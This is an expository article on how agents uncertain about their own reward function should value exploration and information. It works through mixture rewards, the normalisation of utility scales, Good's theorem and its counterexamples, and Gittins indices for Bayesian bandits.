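# Exploration and the value of information for agents uncertain about their own reward function

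## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about its own reward function?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes and has some measure of how good the results are, called a reward function. Chess programs, delivery robots and people planning a holiday are all agents. Most theory assumes that the agent knows its reward function from the start and has to learn only about the world. But an agent can also be uncertain about the reward function itself. A household robot may know what is in every cupboard but not whether its owner would rather eat quickly or eat well. It can guess, or it can give up some time and reward to find out. The theory of exploration and the value of information concerns this choice.

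### The parts of the agent

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard model as a loop. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state, which it uses to choose its next action.

A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen is an example of an agent. Putting a fish in the oven is an action, and the smell ten minutes later is an observation. The cook's world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from its actions, includes the expectation that another ten minutes would dry the fish out. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, in this case how much the family enjoys its dinner. The cook might be 70% confident that the oven runs hot and 50% confident that the children eat fish. An agent's belief state consists of its probabilities for everything it is uncertain about. When the kitchen starts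 to smell of burning, the cook conditionalises, which means updating by Bayes' rule. The cook multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the smell would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The agent must find a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on its internal state, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Many models discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Murphy notes that the agent is completely myopic when γ = 0.

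Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this kind of agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. He may press a button just to find out which game it is. He never has to think about his own brain, because no button changes it. The model is simple largely because Alexei is separate from the game.

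### Unknown payoffs, unknown reward functions and unclear values

A gambler facing two slot machines knows what counts as winning but not what each machine will pay. In an example from Murphy, the machines pay either 1 or 0, and the agent starts with a flat distribution over the first machine's payout rate and a distribution concentrated around 1/2 for the second. One win on the first machine raises its expected rate from 1/2 to 2/3, while one win on the second raises its expected rate only to 3/5, because the agent began with firmer beliefs about that machine. In problems of this form, called multi-armed bandits, the agent learns only about payoffs.

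Not knowing which reward function is the true one is a different problem. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives a small example in which a robot on a grid can go north to collect money or south to fetch a stethoscope. The money is worth 10 under a "banker" reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under a "doctor" one, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The robot gives each function a probability of 1/2 until it enters a square with its father or its mother, who will tell it which one applies. Walking straight to the money doesn't change those probabilities, so the robot has to ask a parent, whereas the gambler learns from the coins that drop out.

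Uncertainty about the reward function formally looks like uncertainty about the environment, since in both cases the agent averages over something unknown. The two differ in what can serve as evidence, and in some problems the agent never observes its reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses one distribution for how actions lead to states and what reward the agent will observe there, and another for which utility function (in effect, which reward function) is the true one. Its agent treats the observed reward as evidence about the true function rather than as the quantity to maximise.

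Being unclear about one's own values is another kind of uncertainty, and it fits the mathematics least well. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) describe Alice, who says that she wants the avocado toast but nearly always eats the cake. A system that learns from her words will be confident that she prefers the toast, and one that learns from her choices will be just as confident that she prefers the cake. She may have been trying to impress her friends, or the cake may be a weakness she wants to overcome. Combining the two sources of evidence by Bayes' rule does not help, because every candidate reward function is very improbable given one source or the other, and the distribution left after rescaling is likely to be meaningless. They propose falling back on a broader distribution.

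Even that remedy assumes that Alice has a true reward function and that it is among the candidates. A commenter on the forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* doubts that anyone can guarantee that the candidates include it. Alice may also have no true reward function. If she has not made up her mind, a probability of 0.5 on cake does not describe a fact that more observation would settle. The formal results about reward uncertainty apply most securely when a true function exists and is among the agent's candidates.

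### Reward hypotheses and the mixture reward

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions in place of a single one, with a probability for each that depends on the history of its interactions, as the reference page *Value learning* recounts. Each candidate in such a pool is a reward hypothesis. (The phrase has an older and unrelated use, for Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.) Call the candidates R₁ to Rₙ and the agent's present probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The mixture reward of an outcome x is then the weighted average

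M(x) = p₁R₁(x) + p₂R₂(x) + … + pₙRₙ(x).

Suppose that there are two reward hypotheses, each with probability 0.5, and three options.

| Option | Payoff under the first hypothesis | Payoff under the second hypothesis | Mixture reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent has nothing more to learn, it takes C, for an expected reward of 6. This is the right choice even though the agent is certain that C is not the best option, since A is better by 4 under the first hypothesis and B is better by 4 under the second. C has the highest expected reward as long as the probability of the first hypothesis is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, one of the gambles has a higher expected reward.

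The same rule holds for long sequences of actions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the policy with the highest expected value under a probability distribution over reward functions is the optimal policy for the average reward function. For a fixed policy, the discounted number of visits to each state depends on how the world works, not on which reward function is true. The policy's value is the sum of the states' rewards weighted by these visits, so its average value over the hypotheses equals its value under the average reward function.

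This holds only while the probabilities stay fixed. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* concludes that an agent which expects no future observation to change its beliefs acts exactly as if the mixture were its known utility function, however uncertain it is. The post argues against the intuition that uncertainty about goals will by itself make an agent cautious, and the running example supports this criticism. The agent takes the safe option, C, because its expected reward is 6, compared with 5 for A or B. If C gave a reward of 4 under both hypotheses, the agent would be just as uncertain but would take A or B and accept an even chance of getting nothing.

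### Why the hypotheses need a common scale

The averages above assume that a payoff of 10 means the same under both hypotheses. If we double every payoff under the second hypothesis, A is still worth 5, but B is worth 10 and C is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 9, so the agent chooses B instead of C.

Doubling the payoffs under the second hypothesis would not change the behaviour of an agent certain of that hypothesis, which would still prefer B to C and C to A. This is because preferences determine a utility function only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. For the uncertain agent, the choice of zero point doesn't matter. Adding 100 to every payoff under the second hypothesis raises all three averages by 50 and leaves their order unchanged. But the choice of unit can change what the agent does. If we multiply the payoffs under the second hypothesis by k, the agent chooses C only when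 k is between 2/3 and 3/2. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* discusses the general case of a single agent unsure of its own utility function, and concludes that a weighted sum of the possible functions is meaningless until someone has chosen a scale for each.

One response is to use a fixed rule to put every hypothesised reward function on a standard scale. A companion post, also titled *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, lists several such rules, including max-min normalisation, which gives every function the same maximum and minimum. If these are set to 1 and 0, the doubling no longer has any effect, and C again scores highest, with 0.6 against 0.5 for A and B.

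But the rule's answer depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add to the original payoffs an option D that pays 0 under the first hypothesis and −10 under the second. Nobody would choose D, but it stretches the second hypothesis's range from 10 to 20 and so halves the weight of every difference within that range. After normalisation, A scores 0.75, C scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5, so adding D has moved the choice from C to A. A commenter on the first of the two posts raises a similar objection, that it should not be possible to rig the result in favour of one theory by including impossible outcomes that are very good or very bad under the other theory.

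The difficulty is worst when the hypotheses are rival moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) uses the same weighted sum, with moral theories in place of reward hypotheses, and warns that if one theory's values happen to be expressed in units a millionth the size of another's, that theory will get far too much weight. The paper reports no clear way to put utilitarianism and deontology on one scale and suggests that their judgements may be incomparable. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, agrees that the general schemes proposed so far have apparently fatal flaws, and instead looks for classes of theories that share enough principles to be compared.

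Since none of the fixed rules seems neutral, the relative scale is best treated as something the designer specifies, along with the probabilities. This is sometimes easy. If the two hypotheses are guesses about what one customer would pay for each result, both can be measured in money. The running example assumes a common unit of this kind.

### Exploration as a consequence of planning

Now suppose the agent chooses twice instead of once and sees each payoff. Taking C both times yields 12, and the agent learns nothing from the first payoff of 6 because both hypotheses predict it. Taking A first has an expected payoff of only 5, but the agent will receive either 10 or 0 and learn which hypothesis is true. It can then collect 10 in the second round by repeating A or switching to B, for an expected total of 15. Taking A first is exploration, meaning that the agent chooses an action for what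 it may reveal, even though another action is better on present beliefs.

The agent found this plan by maximising expected reward over two rounds, taking into account how its beliefs would differ in the second. It needed no curiosity to do so. With a discount factor of γ, exploring is worth 5 + 10γ and not exploring is worth 6 + 6γ, so exploring is better only if γ exceeds 1/4.

The general method is to treat the belief state as part of the situation in which the agent finds itself, so that an action leads to new beliefs in the same way as it leads to a new place. Let V(b) be the most that an agent with belief state b can expect from now on. When the available options stay the same from round to round, V satisfies

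V(b) = max over a of [ M(a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ],

where M(a) is the mixture reward of action a on present beliefs, the sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the belief state after the agent has conditionalised on o. The first term covers immediate reward. The second covers everything later, including the benefit of choosing with better information. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) develops this equation for an agent that knows its reward function and is unsure how the world responds to its actions, with unknown rewards as an extension. It calls any policy that maximises such an expression Bayes-optimal. Bayes-optimal is not the same as ideal. An agent told the truth at the start would collect 20 in the two rounds, and the Bayes-optimal agent expects 15, because it has to pay for what it learns.

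*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the Bayes-optimal policy as the greedy policy in an enlarged problem whose states include the agent's beliefs. When this policy takes an action that looks like a sacrifice from outside, that action has the highest value in the enlarged problem. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) make a related observation about planning when an agent cannot see the whole state of the world. The method does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to gain information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask a question also arrives later, and one that drives into a wall also learns that it is in a dead end.

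Many practical systems treat exploration as a separate component. Murphy describes agents that pick a random action some fixed fraction of the time, and others that receive a bonus for actions they have seldom tried. Neither method accounts for whether the knowledge will be useful. A Bayes-optimal agent, according to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reduces uncertainty only where doing so raises expected future returns. Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with less selective exploration using a household robot that won't bake its owners a cake until it has learned how they want the walls painted.

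Engineers settle for the cruder methods mainly because solving the equation takes so much computation. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* calculates that a problem with five physical states can lead to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations of state and belief within ten steps. The equation is therefore more useful for defining good exploration than for carrying it out.

The definition leaves three questions open. The first is how to value exploration in practice, in the same units as the reward given up to explore. The natural starting point is I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker. The second is whether exploring is always worth the lost reward for an agent uncertain about its reward function, given that some experiments sacrifice a lot of reward and some mistakes are permanent. The third concerns self-modification. The equation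 uses the world model to predict what each action will reveal, and it assumes that no action alters the model, an assumption Alexei can make. An agent that can rewrite its own world model might improve its predictions, or might only make its prospects look better than they are.

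## Why is free information worth having, and when is it not?

In the two-round example, the agent gave up one point of immediate reward to explore. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the value of the information, and the simplest case is information that is free. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent which maximises expected payoff never lowers that payoff by making a free observation before it chooses. Ahmed and Salow recount in *Don't Look Now* that his note began with A. J. Ayer's question of why we should bother to make new observations. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, finds the result earlier, in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s without publishing it.

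### Good's theorem

Suppose the agent chooses among options a whose payoff U(a, s) depends on an unknown state s, such as which reward hypothesis is true. Before choosing, it can make an observation with possible results e. The proof, which Skyrms restates in *The Value of Knowledge*, compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. Let

g(e, a) = Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s) · U(a, s)

be the part of option a's expected payoff that comes from cases in which the result is e. An agent that chooses at once must take the same option whatever the result would have been, so it expects

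max over a of [ Σₑ g(e, a) ].

An agent that observes first conditionalises on e and then takes the option with the highest expected payoff. Given e, the expected payoff of option a is g(e, a)/P(e). Since e occurs with probability P(e), that factor cancels, and the agent expects

Σₑ [ max over a of g(e, a) ].

Let a* be the best option given the agent's present beliefs. For every result e, the largest value of g(e, a) over all options a is at least g(e, a*). Adding these inequalities over all results proves the theorem that the agent expects at least as much from observing first as from choosing immediately.

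The gain is strictly positive when there is a positive probability of a result that would make another option better than a*. A result that only makes another option as good as a* adds nothing.

Ahmed and Salow explain the proof by analogy with a government that wants to maximise total income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state can't lower the total, because each state earns at least as much as it would under the best national regime.

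The theorem is about expectations, so even true information can lead to a worse outcome. In an example of Pettigrew's, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so the agent would stay in. If it learns that there is no rain, the average for going out rises to 10 and it goes out, but on a windy day it gets 6 instead of 8. It should still want to find out whether it is raining, because doing so raises its expected payoff from 8 to 9.33.

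### What a test is worth

The value of information is the expected payoff of deciding after an observation minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. In the running example, an agent that decides without observing takes C and gets 6. A perfect test would let it take whichever of A and B yields 10, so the test is worth 4. No other information about the two hypotheses can be worth more.

Now suppose a test is 80% accurate, meaning that its result is correct with probability 0.8 whichever hypothesis is true. The result raises the agent's probability for the hypothesis it favours to 0.8. The gamble on that hypothesis is then worth 8, so the test is worth 2. The figure of 8 already accounts for the one time in five that the result is wrong and the agent gets nothing.

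A 60% accurate test also changes the agent's beliefs, from 0.5 to 0.6, but it is worth nothing because the favoured gamble then has an expected payoff of 6, the same as C. A test with accuracy q is worth nothing when q is between 0.5 and 0.6, and 10q − 6 when q is higher.

Information gain, the expected change in the agent's probabilities measured in bits, is positive for any test that is better than a coin toss, even if the result could not alter a decision.

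| Test | Expected payoff | Value of information | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One 60% test | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Two independent 60% tests | 6.48 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| One 80% test | 8 | 2 | 0.28 |
| Perfect test | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The pair of 60% tests is worth 0.48, even though each test alone is worth nothing. With probability 0.52 the two results agree. The agent's probability for the hypothesis they support is then 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, and the matching gamble is worth about 6.92. With probability 0.48 the results conflict, so the agent returns to 0.5 and takes C for 6. The average is 6.48, which is 0.48 more than C. A third test would add nothing, because a two-to-one split leaves the agent at 0.6, where it is indifferent between the matching gamble and C. A fourth would bring the total value of the tests to about 0.83.

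So information can have increasing returns, and an agent that evaluates tests one at a time can go wrong. Suppose each test lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. At 0.5, the agent never finds the next test worth running on its own, yet running two together gives a net gain of 0.08, so it has to evaluate whole plans of inquiry.

An agent accounts for the cost of an inquiry by subtracting it from the inquiry's expected value. Pettigrew points out that the agent can use the same method to compare one inquiry with another, or with a different activity such as making a sandwich, and that the method still works when the agent doesn't know which decision it will face. The agent must then also conditionalise on the decision once it learns what it is, because the options available may be evidence about the world.

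Pettigrew also describes an observation as giving the agent a new option. A perfect test in effect adds the option "A if the first hypothesis is true, B if the second is", which yields 10 either way. If the agent already had that option, the test would be worth nothing.

### Why the expected posterior must equal the prior

An agent can expect an observation to change its probabilities, but it can't expect to change them in a particular direction on average. For any hypothesis h,

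Σₑ P(e) · P(h | e) = Σₑ P(h and e) = P(h),

because the possible results divide up all the cases in which h is true. Suppose the agent gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and takes the 80% test. A favourable result has a probability of 0.62 and raises 0.7 to about 0.90, while an unfavourable one has a probability of 0.38 and lowers it to about 0.37. The weighted average is 0.7. An agent that expected to end up more confident on average would already have grounds to be more confident now.

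This rule also shows why free information helps. In the running example, a graph of the best option's payoff against the probability of the first hypothesis falls from 10 at probability 0 to 6 at 0.4, stays flat to 0.6, and climbs back to 10 at 1. An observation moves the agent's probability from 0.5 to points on either side that average 0.5. Because the graph's slope never decreases, the average payoff at those points is at least the payoff at 0.5. The 60% test has no value because it moves the probability only to 0.4 or 0.6, the two ends of the flat stretch.

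Skyrms uses this reasoning to extend the theorem to changes of belief that come from no identifiable evidence, such as those that come from thinking a problem over. The agent only needs to regard the change as learning. Roughly, this means that its current probability for a claim, given that it will later assign the claim 0.8, must be 0.8.

Satisfying the averaging rule does not guarantee that free information is worth having. Suppose a test's result is always wrong and an agent takes each result at face value. Half the time its probability for the first hypothesis goes to 1, and half the time it goes to 0, so the average is still 0.5. But the agent picks the wrong gamble every time and gets 0 instead of 6.

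### The premises of the proof

Good's proof is short, but it depends on a good deal of background.

- The agent has a single probability for each possibility, and the probabilities of the separate results add up to one.
- What the agent learns is true, and the things it might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in every case.
- The agent will conditionalise on what it learns and then take the best option, and it is certain of this.
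- It ranks options by expected payoff, and its probabilities for the states do not depend on which option it is considering.
- Observing costs nothing and leaves the state of the world, the options and their payoffs as they were.

An agent that expects to update badly can have good reason to refuse free information, and the same problem arises when an agent can rewrite its own world model. Even for an agent that updates correctly, free information can fail to be worth having when any one of the other premises doesn't hold.

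### Evidence that misleads about itself

Ahmed and Salow adapt a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A clock has one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions. At a glance you can tell the position to within one step, so if the hand is at 53 you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. You can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar. Before looking, you think each bet is worth 50 cents, so you buy neither. If you look and the hand is at 53, two of the three positions you can't rule out are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even position, you buy the bet on odd and lose. You can work this out in advance, so you should not look.

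The proof doesn't apply because the things you might learn overlap. When the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. It could then still be at 52, where you would have learned "51, 52 or 53" instead. So you can have a piece of evidence without knowing that it is your evidence. If you did know, you could infer that the hand was at 53.

One objection is that a glance would leave you more confident in the middle position than in its neighbours. Ahmed and Salow accept that this may happen, but calculate that suitably priced bets still cause trouble whenever each neighbour gets a probability above 0.25. The idea of looking before you leap doesn't exclude eyesight that produces such probabilities.

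Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, gives a case that does not depend on a margin of error. Suppose you are 99% confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is sandalwood but white under red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. If neither sense is fooled, you see that the wall is red and smell that it is sandalwood, so your confidence rises to 1. If one sense is fooled, you learn only the fact that the other gets right, and conditionalising on it still raises your confidence to about 99.5%. Your confidence therefore rises whatever happens, which violates the averaging rule. Now suppose you must choose between a sure 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood. You currently prefer the sure payment, but you know you would take the bet after inspecting the wall. By your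 present probabilities, inspecting it first would lower your expected payoff by 0.0025.

Das's argument assumes that facts about the outside world, such as that the wall is red, can be part of a person's evidence. Someone who thinks evidence consists only of how things look and smell can reject the example. On that view, you learn that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood, which you already expected, and your confidence stays at 99%.

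Another reply changes the rule for updating. Miriam Schoenfield has shown that the best plan in such cases is to conditionalise on the fact that you received your evidence, and Pettigrew notes that Good's result then holds for every kind of evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can follow this plan, since you may not know what evidence you received. Pettigrew accepts that the clock case can arise and keeps ordinary conditionalising. He advises against looking at the clock when the decision depends on whether the reading is odd or even. Looking would be a good idea if the bet were on which half of the dial the hand was in.

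Kevin Dorst and colleagues have worked out exactly what condition an agent must meet to welcome an observation whatever decision it faces. Pettigrew calls the condition Total Trust. It requires that, for any quantity and any threshold, if the agent supposes that its later self will expect the quantity to be at least the threshold, then on that supposition it must now expect the same. The condition fails in the clock example because the agent's later self expects a profit from the bet on even only when the hand is at an odd position, and given an odd position, the agent now expects to lose 60 cents.

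The Total Trust result is the most useful of the recent ones because it replaces the requirement that evidence be true and non-overlapping with a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient. When Total Trust fails, the agent should avoid the evidence for at least one decision, but there may be many others for which it should seek it. Pettigrew describes an investigator who can question a chief executive's loyal assistant about a fraud. The assistant will lie if the chief executive committed it and will otherwise name the culprit. If nobody could prosecute the chief executive anyway, the lie does no harm and the interview is worth having.

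### Imprecise and unusual probabilities

Some theorists hold that an agent with little evidence should have a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show how this can make free information unwelcome. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss decides which urn a marble will come from, and you can take a bet that wins 3 if it is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before you know which urn it is, the probability of black is exactly 0.5 and the bet's expected value is 1. Once you know, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold any number of the black marbles. This spreading of probabilities is called dilation, and it means the bet's expected value now ranges from −1 to 3.

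The result depends on the agent's decision rule. Under gamma-maximin, which ranks each option by its lowest expected value, the agent would refuse the bet after learning the urn and end up with 0, so it would give up any amount less than 1 to avoid being told. Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* likewise argues that an agent using sets of probabilities can do better by ignoring information, even when it is relevant.

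Bradley and Steele respond by recommending a more permissive rule, under which an agent may choose an option unless another option beats it under every probability in the set. They prove that this rule never requires the agent to pay to avoid free evidence. But the rule sometimes permits paying, so the reply only partly succeeds for anyone who thinks such payments are irrational. According to Bradley and Steele, earlier work shows that no other rule for imprecise probabilities does better on this point.

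An agent with a single probability function can also prefer to avoid free information, if the function is unusual enough. Suppose the agent in the running example can look at a positive whole number before choosing. Under the first reward hypothesis the number is n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and under the second every positive whole number is equally likely. Ordinary probability theory does not allow the second distribution, since infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one. Some theorists allow it by giving each number a probability of zero and the whole set a probability of one. Whichever number the agent sees then had a positive probability under the first hypothesis and zero probability under the second, so the agent becomes certain of the first hypothesis and takes A. By its present beliefs A is worth 5 and C is worth 6, so it would give up as much as 1 unit of expected reward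 to avoid looking.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld have studied priors of this kind. The proof that free information is worth having fails here because the probabilities of the separate results add up to only one half. The usual reply is to insist on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities, listed one by one, must add up to the probability of the whole. That rule excludes picking a whole number at random with every number equally likely. A more practical reply is that any real instrument can distinguish only finitely many results, so the proof needs only finite sums.

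### Other rules for choosing

The proof also fails for agents that do not maximise expected payoff. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, five million on tickets 2 to 11 and one million on the rest. But if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, the same people would rather have five million on tickets 2 to 11 than one million on tickets 1 to 11. This is the Allais paradox, and no assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility.

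Suppose such a person can find out whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the two problems become identical, so the person must choose the same way in both and will go against their original preference in at least one. If it isn't, both options in each problem pay the same and the choice doesn't matter. In at least one of the problems, then, the information can only lead the person to choose an option they now think is worse.

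A defender of Good can reply that these preferences are irrational because someone who would pay to remain ignorant can be exploited. Ahmed and Salow find this inconclusive, since a theory designed to permit caution about risk may reasonably count the chance of being misled as a risk. They instead defend a weaker principle than Good's, that you should make your action depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. For example, you could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of copper and another if it isn't, without ever learning which. The principle holds because this adds options without removing any. Looking first also makes your action depend on the answer, but in the clock and lottery cases you would then choose differently from how you would have programmed the computer.

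Evidential decision theory leads to another failure. This theory evaluates an option by how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned that it had chosen that option. The theory's best-known test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because that has an expected value of $900,000, compared with $101,000 for taking both.

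Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box first, with a warning that the predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. If the agent looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because that gets it $1,000 more. But taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. The agent therefore expects only $101,000 if it looks, which is less than it expects if it doesn't, so it refuses even though looking is free.

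Causal decision theorists, who count only what an action brings about, see this as a reason to reject the evidential theory. The money is either already in the box or not, and looking can't remove it. Pettigrew reports a result by Michael Nielsen that supports them. Among theories that evaluate an option by supposing that the agent chooses it, free information always has value only in a particular kind of causal theory. An evidential agent can consistently answer that the look isn't free, because accepting it is itself bad news about the box. But this answer means giving up the ordinary idea that looking is free when it changes nothing in the world.

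### When looking changes the situation

Information isn't free in Good's sense if getting it changes what the agent is choosing between. Skyrms mentions an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to tell you the end of the novel you are reading.

In the most important cases where free information hurts you, other people can see that you have it. Suppose you own a sealed box that is equally likely to be full or empty. A full box is worth 8 to you and 10 to a buyer, and an empty one is worth nothing to either of you. If neither of you has looked inside, the box is worth 4 to you and 5 to the buyer, so you can sell it for 4.5. If the buyer sees you look, the sale falls through. The buyer knows that you would now accept a price below 8 only if the box were empty, and won't pay 8 or more for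 a box worth 5 on average. You keep a box worth 4 on average instead of selling it for 4.5, so looking leaves you 0.5 worse off on average.

The best reply is that your looking changes the buyer's behaviour, and therefore your options, so this is not a counterexample. If you could look in secret, the theorem would apply again. You would keep a full box and sell an empty one for 4.5, for an average of 6.25, and looking would be worth 1.75.

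## How does the Gittins index price exploration?

Good's theorem applies when an agent can make an observation without giving up any reward. Often, though, an agent can learn about an option only by choosing it, and so gives up the reward it could have earned elsewhere. A doctor who gives a patient a new drug learns something that may help the next patient, but passes over the treatment that looked best for this one. The multi-armed bandit is the simplest model of this conflict. Its discounted Bayesian form has an exact solution, the Gittins index, which assigns each uncertain option a value in the same units as the reward.

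### The discounted Bayesian bandit

In each of infinitely many rounds, the agent plays one of several options, called arms. Each arm has a fixed but unknown parameter, such as its success rate, and the agent has a prior distribution for it. Playing an arm yields a reward, which the agent uses to update its beliefs about that arm by Bayes' rule. Its beliefs about the other arms don't change. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward in round t and γ is the discount factor.

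Most of the examples below use an arm whose reward is either 1 (a success) or 0 (a failure). Under a uniform prior, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An agent that starts with this prior and sees s successes and f failures expects the next play to succeed with probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

The equation that defines Bayes-optimal behaviour covers this problem, but the belief state has to record the results from every arm. By the formula in Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, solving it for three treatments and a horizon of 100 patients takes about 1.1 billion calculations. The problem had a reputation for being hopeless. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, repeats Peter Whittle's story about a well-known colleague who was asked what he would say if someone had solved it. He replied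 that it was not the sort of problem that could be solved. John Gittins and Jones presented a solution in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974. By Villar and colleagues' count, their method needs 4,851 calculations for the same horizon, however many treatments there are.

### An uncertain arm and its equivalent sure payment

Suppose the agent has one uncertain arm and can switch at any time to a guaranteed reward of λ per round. The agent learns nothing from the guaranteed reward, so if it was right to switch, it has no reason to switch back. It therefore needs only a stopping rule, which specifies when to leave the arm for good. The arm's Gittins index is the value of λ at which the agent is indifferent between starting on the arm and taking the guaranteed reward immediately.

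Let τ be the round in which the agent leaves. Compared with taking λ throughout, playing the arm until τ gains

E[ Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λ) ],

where the sum runs over the rounds before τ. This gain is zero when λ equals the expected discounted reward divided by the expected discounted time. The index is the best such ratio that any stopping rule can achieve:

G = max over τ ≥ 1 of E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ] / E[ Σ γᵗ ].

A stopping rule can use only what the agent has seen so far. Weber illustrates this with David Kendall's joke recipe for perfect toast, which is to wait until the toast starts to smoke and then subtract seven seconds. Nobody can follow the recipe, because the smoke appears seven seconds after the toast should have come out.

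If we leave B out for now, the agent in the running example chooses between A and a sure 6 from C. One play of A shows whether it pays 10 or 0, so the best plan is to try A once and stay only if it pays 10. This plan has a discounted reward of 5/(1 − γ) and a discounted time of (1 − γ/2)/(1 − γ). Dividing the reward by the time gives A an index of 10/(2 − γ). If γ is 0, the index is 5, the same as the mixture reward. If γ is 0.9, the index is 9.09, and the agent would turn down a sure 9 to try A. With a sure 6 from C, the agent explores whenever γ is above 1/3, because the index then exceeds 6.

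The index of an uncertain arm is higher than its mean because the agent can stay with the arm if it turns out well and leave if it turns out badly. The difference between the index and the mean is the most expected reward the agent would give up in the first round to try the arm.

### A case worked by hand

Now take an arm with a uniform prior on its success rate, and let γ be 0.9. The mean is 0.5. Consider the plan of trying the arm once, staying for ever after a success and leaving after a failure. The first play is worth 0.5. With probability 0.5 it succeeds, and the agent then expects 2/3 per round. All later rounds together have a discounted length of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the plan's ratio is

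(0.5 + 0.5 × 9 × 2/3) / (1 + 0.5 × 9) = 3.5/5.5 ≈ 0.636.

The index is the best ratio over all plans, so it is at least 0.636. Playing the arm until its first failure gives a higher ratio of about 0.677, found by summing a series in which the first k plays all succeed with probability 1/(k + 1).

We get an upper bound by supposing that a single play reveals the success rate exactly. The agent would then stay whenever the rate was above λ, and it would be indifferent about starting when 0.5 − λ + 9(1 − λ)²/2 = 0, which gives λ ≈ 0.760. A real play reveals less, so the index must lie between 0.677 and 0.760. Weber's table of exact values gives 0.7029.

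*Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) uses bounds of this kind, one looking a single step ahead and one assuming full revelation, to start a computer search for the index. The program tries a guaranteed reward halfway between the bounds and works backwards from a distant round, treating learning as finished by then. If playing the arm is worth more than the guaranteed reward, the program raises that reward, and otherwise it lowers it. Edwards wrote the software because many researchers believed the index was too hard to compute. For arms with rewards of 1 or 0, it found the index for 5,151 belief states in just over four minutes.

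The index is higher for a more patient agent, meaning one with a higher discount factor. The values below for a discount factor of 0.75 come from *Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary page that reproduces part of Gittins's 1979 table, and the values for 0.99 come from Villar and colleagues. The bounds are calculated by arithmetic.

| Discount factor | Try once, then commit | Leave at the first failure | Gittins index | If one play revealed everything |
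|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.6211 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.636 | 0.677 | 0.7029 | 0.760 |
| 0.99 | 0.663 | 0.793 | 0.8699 | 0.909 |

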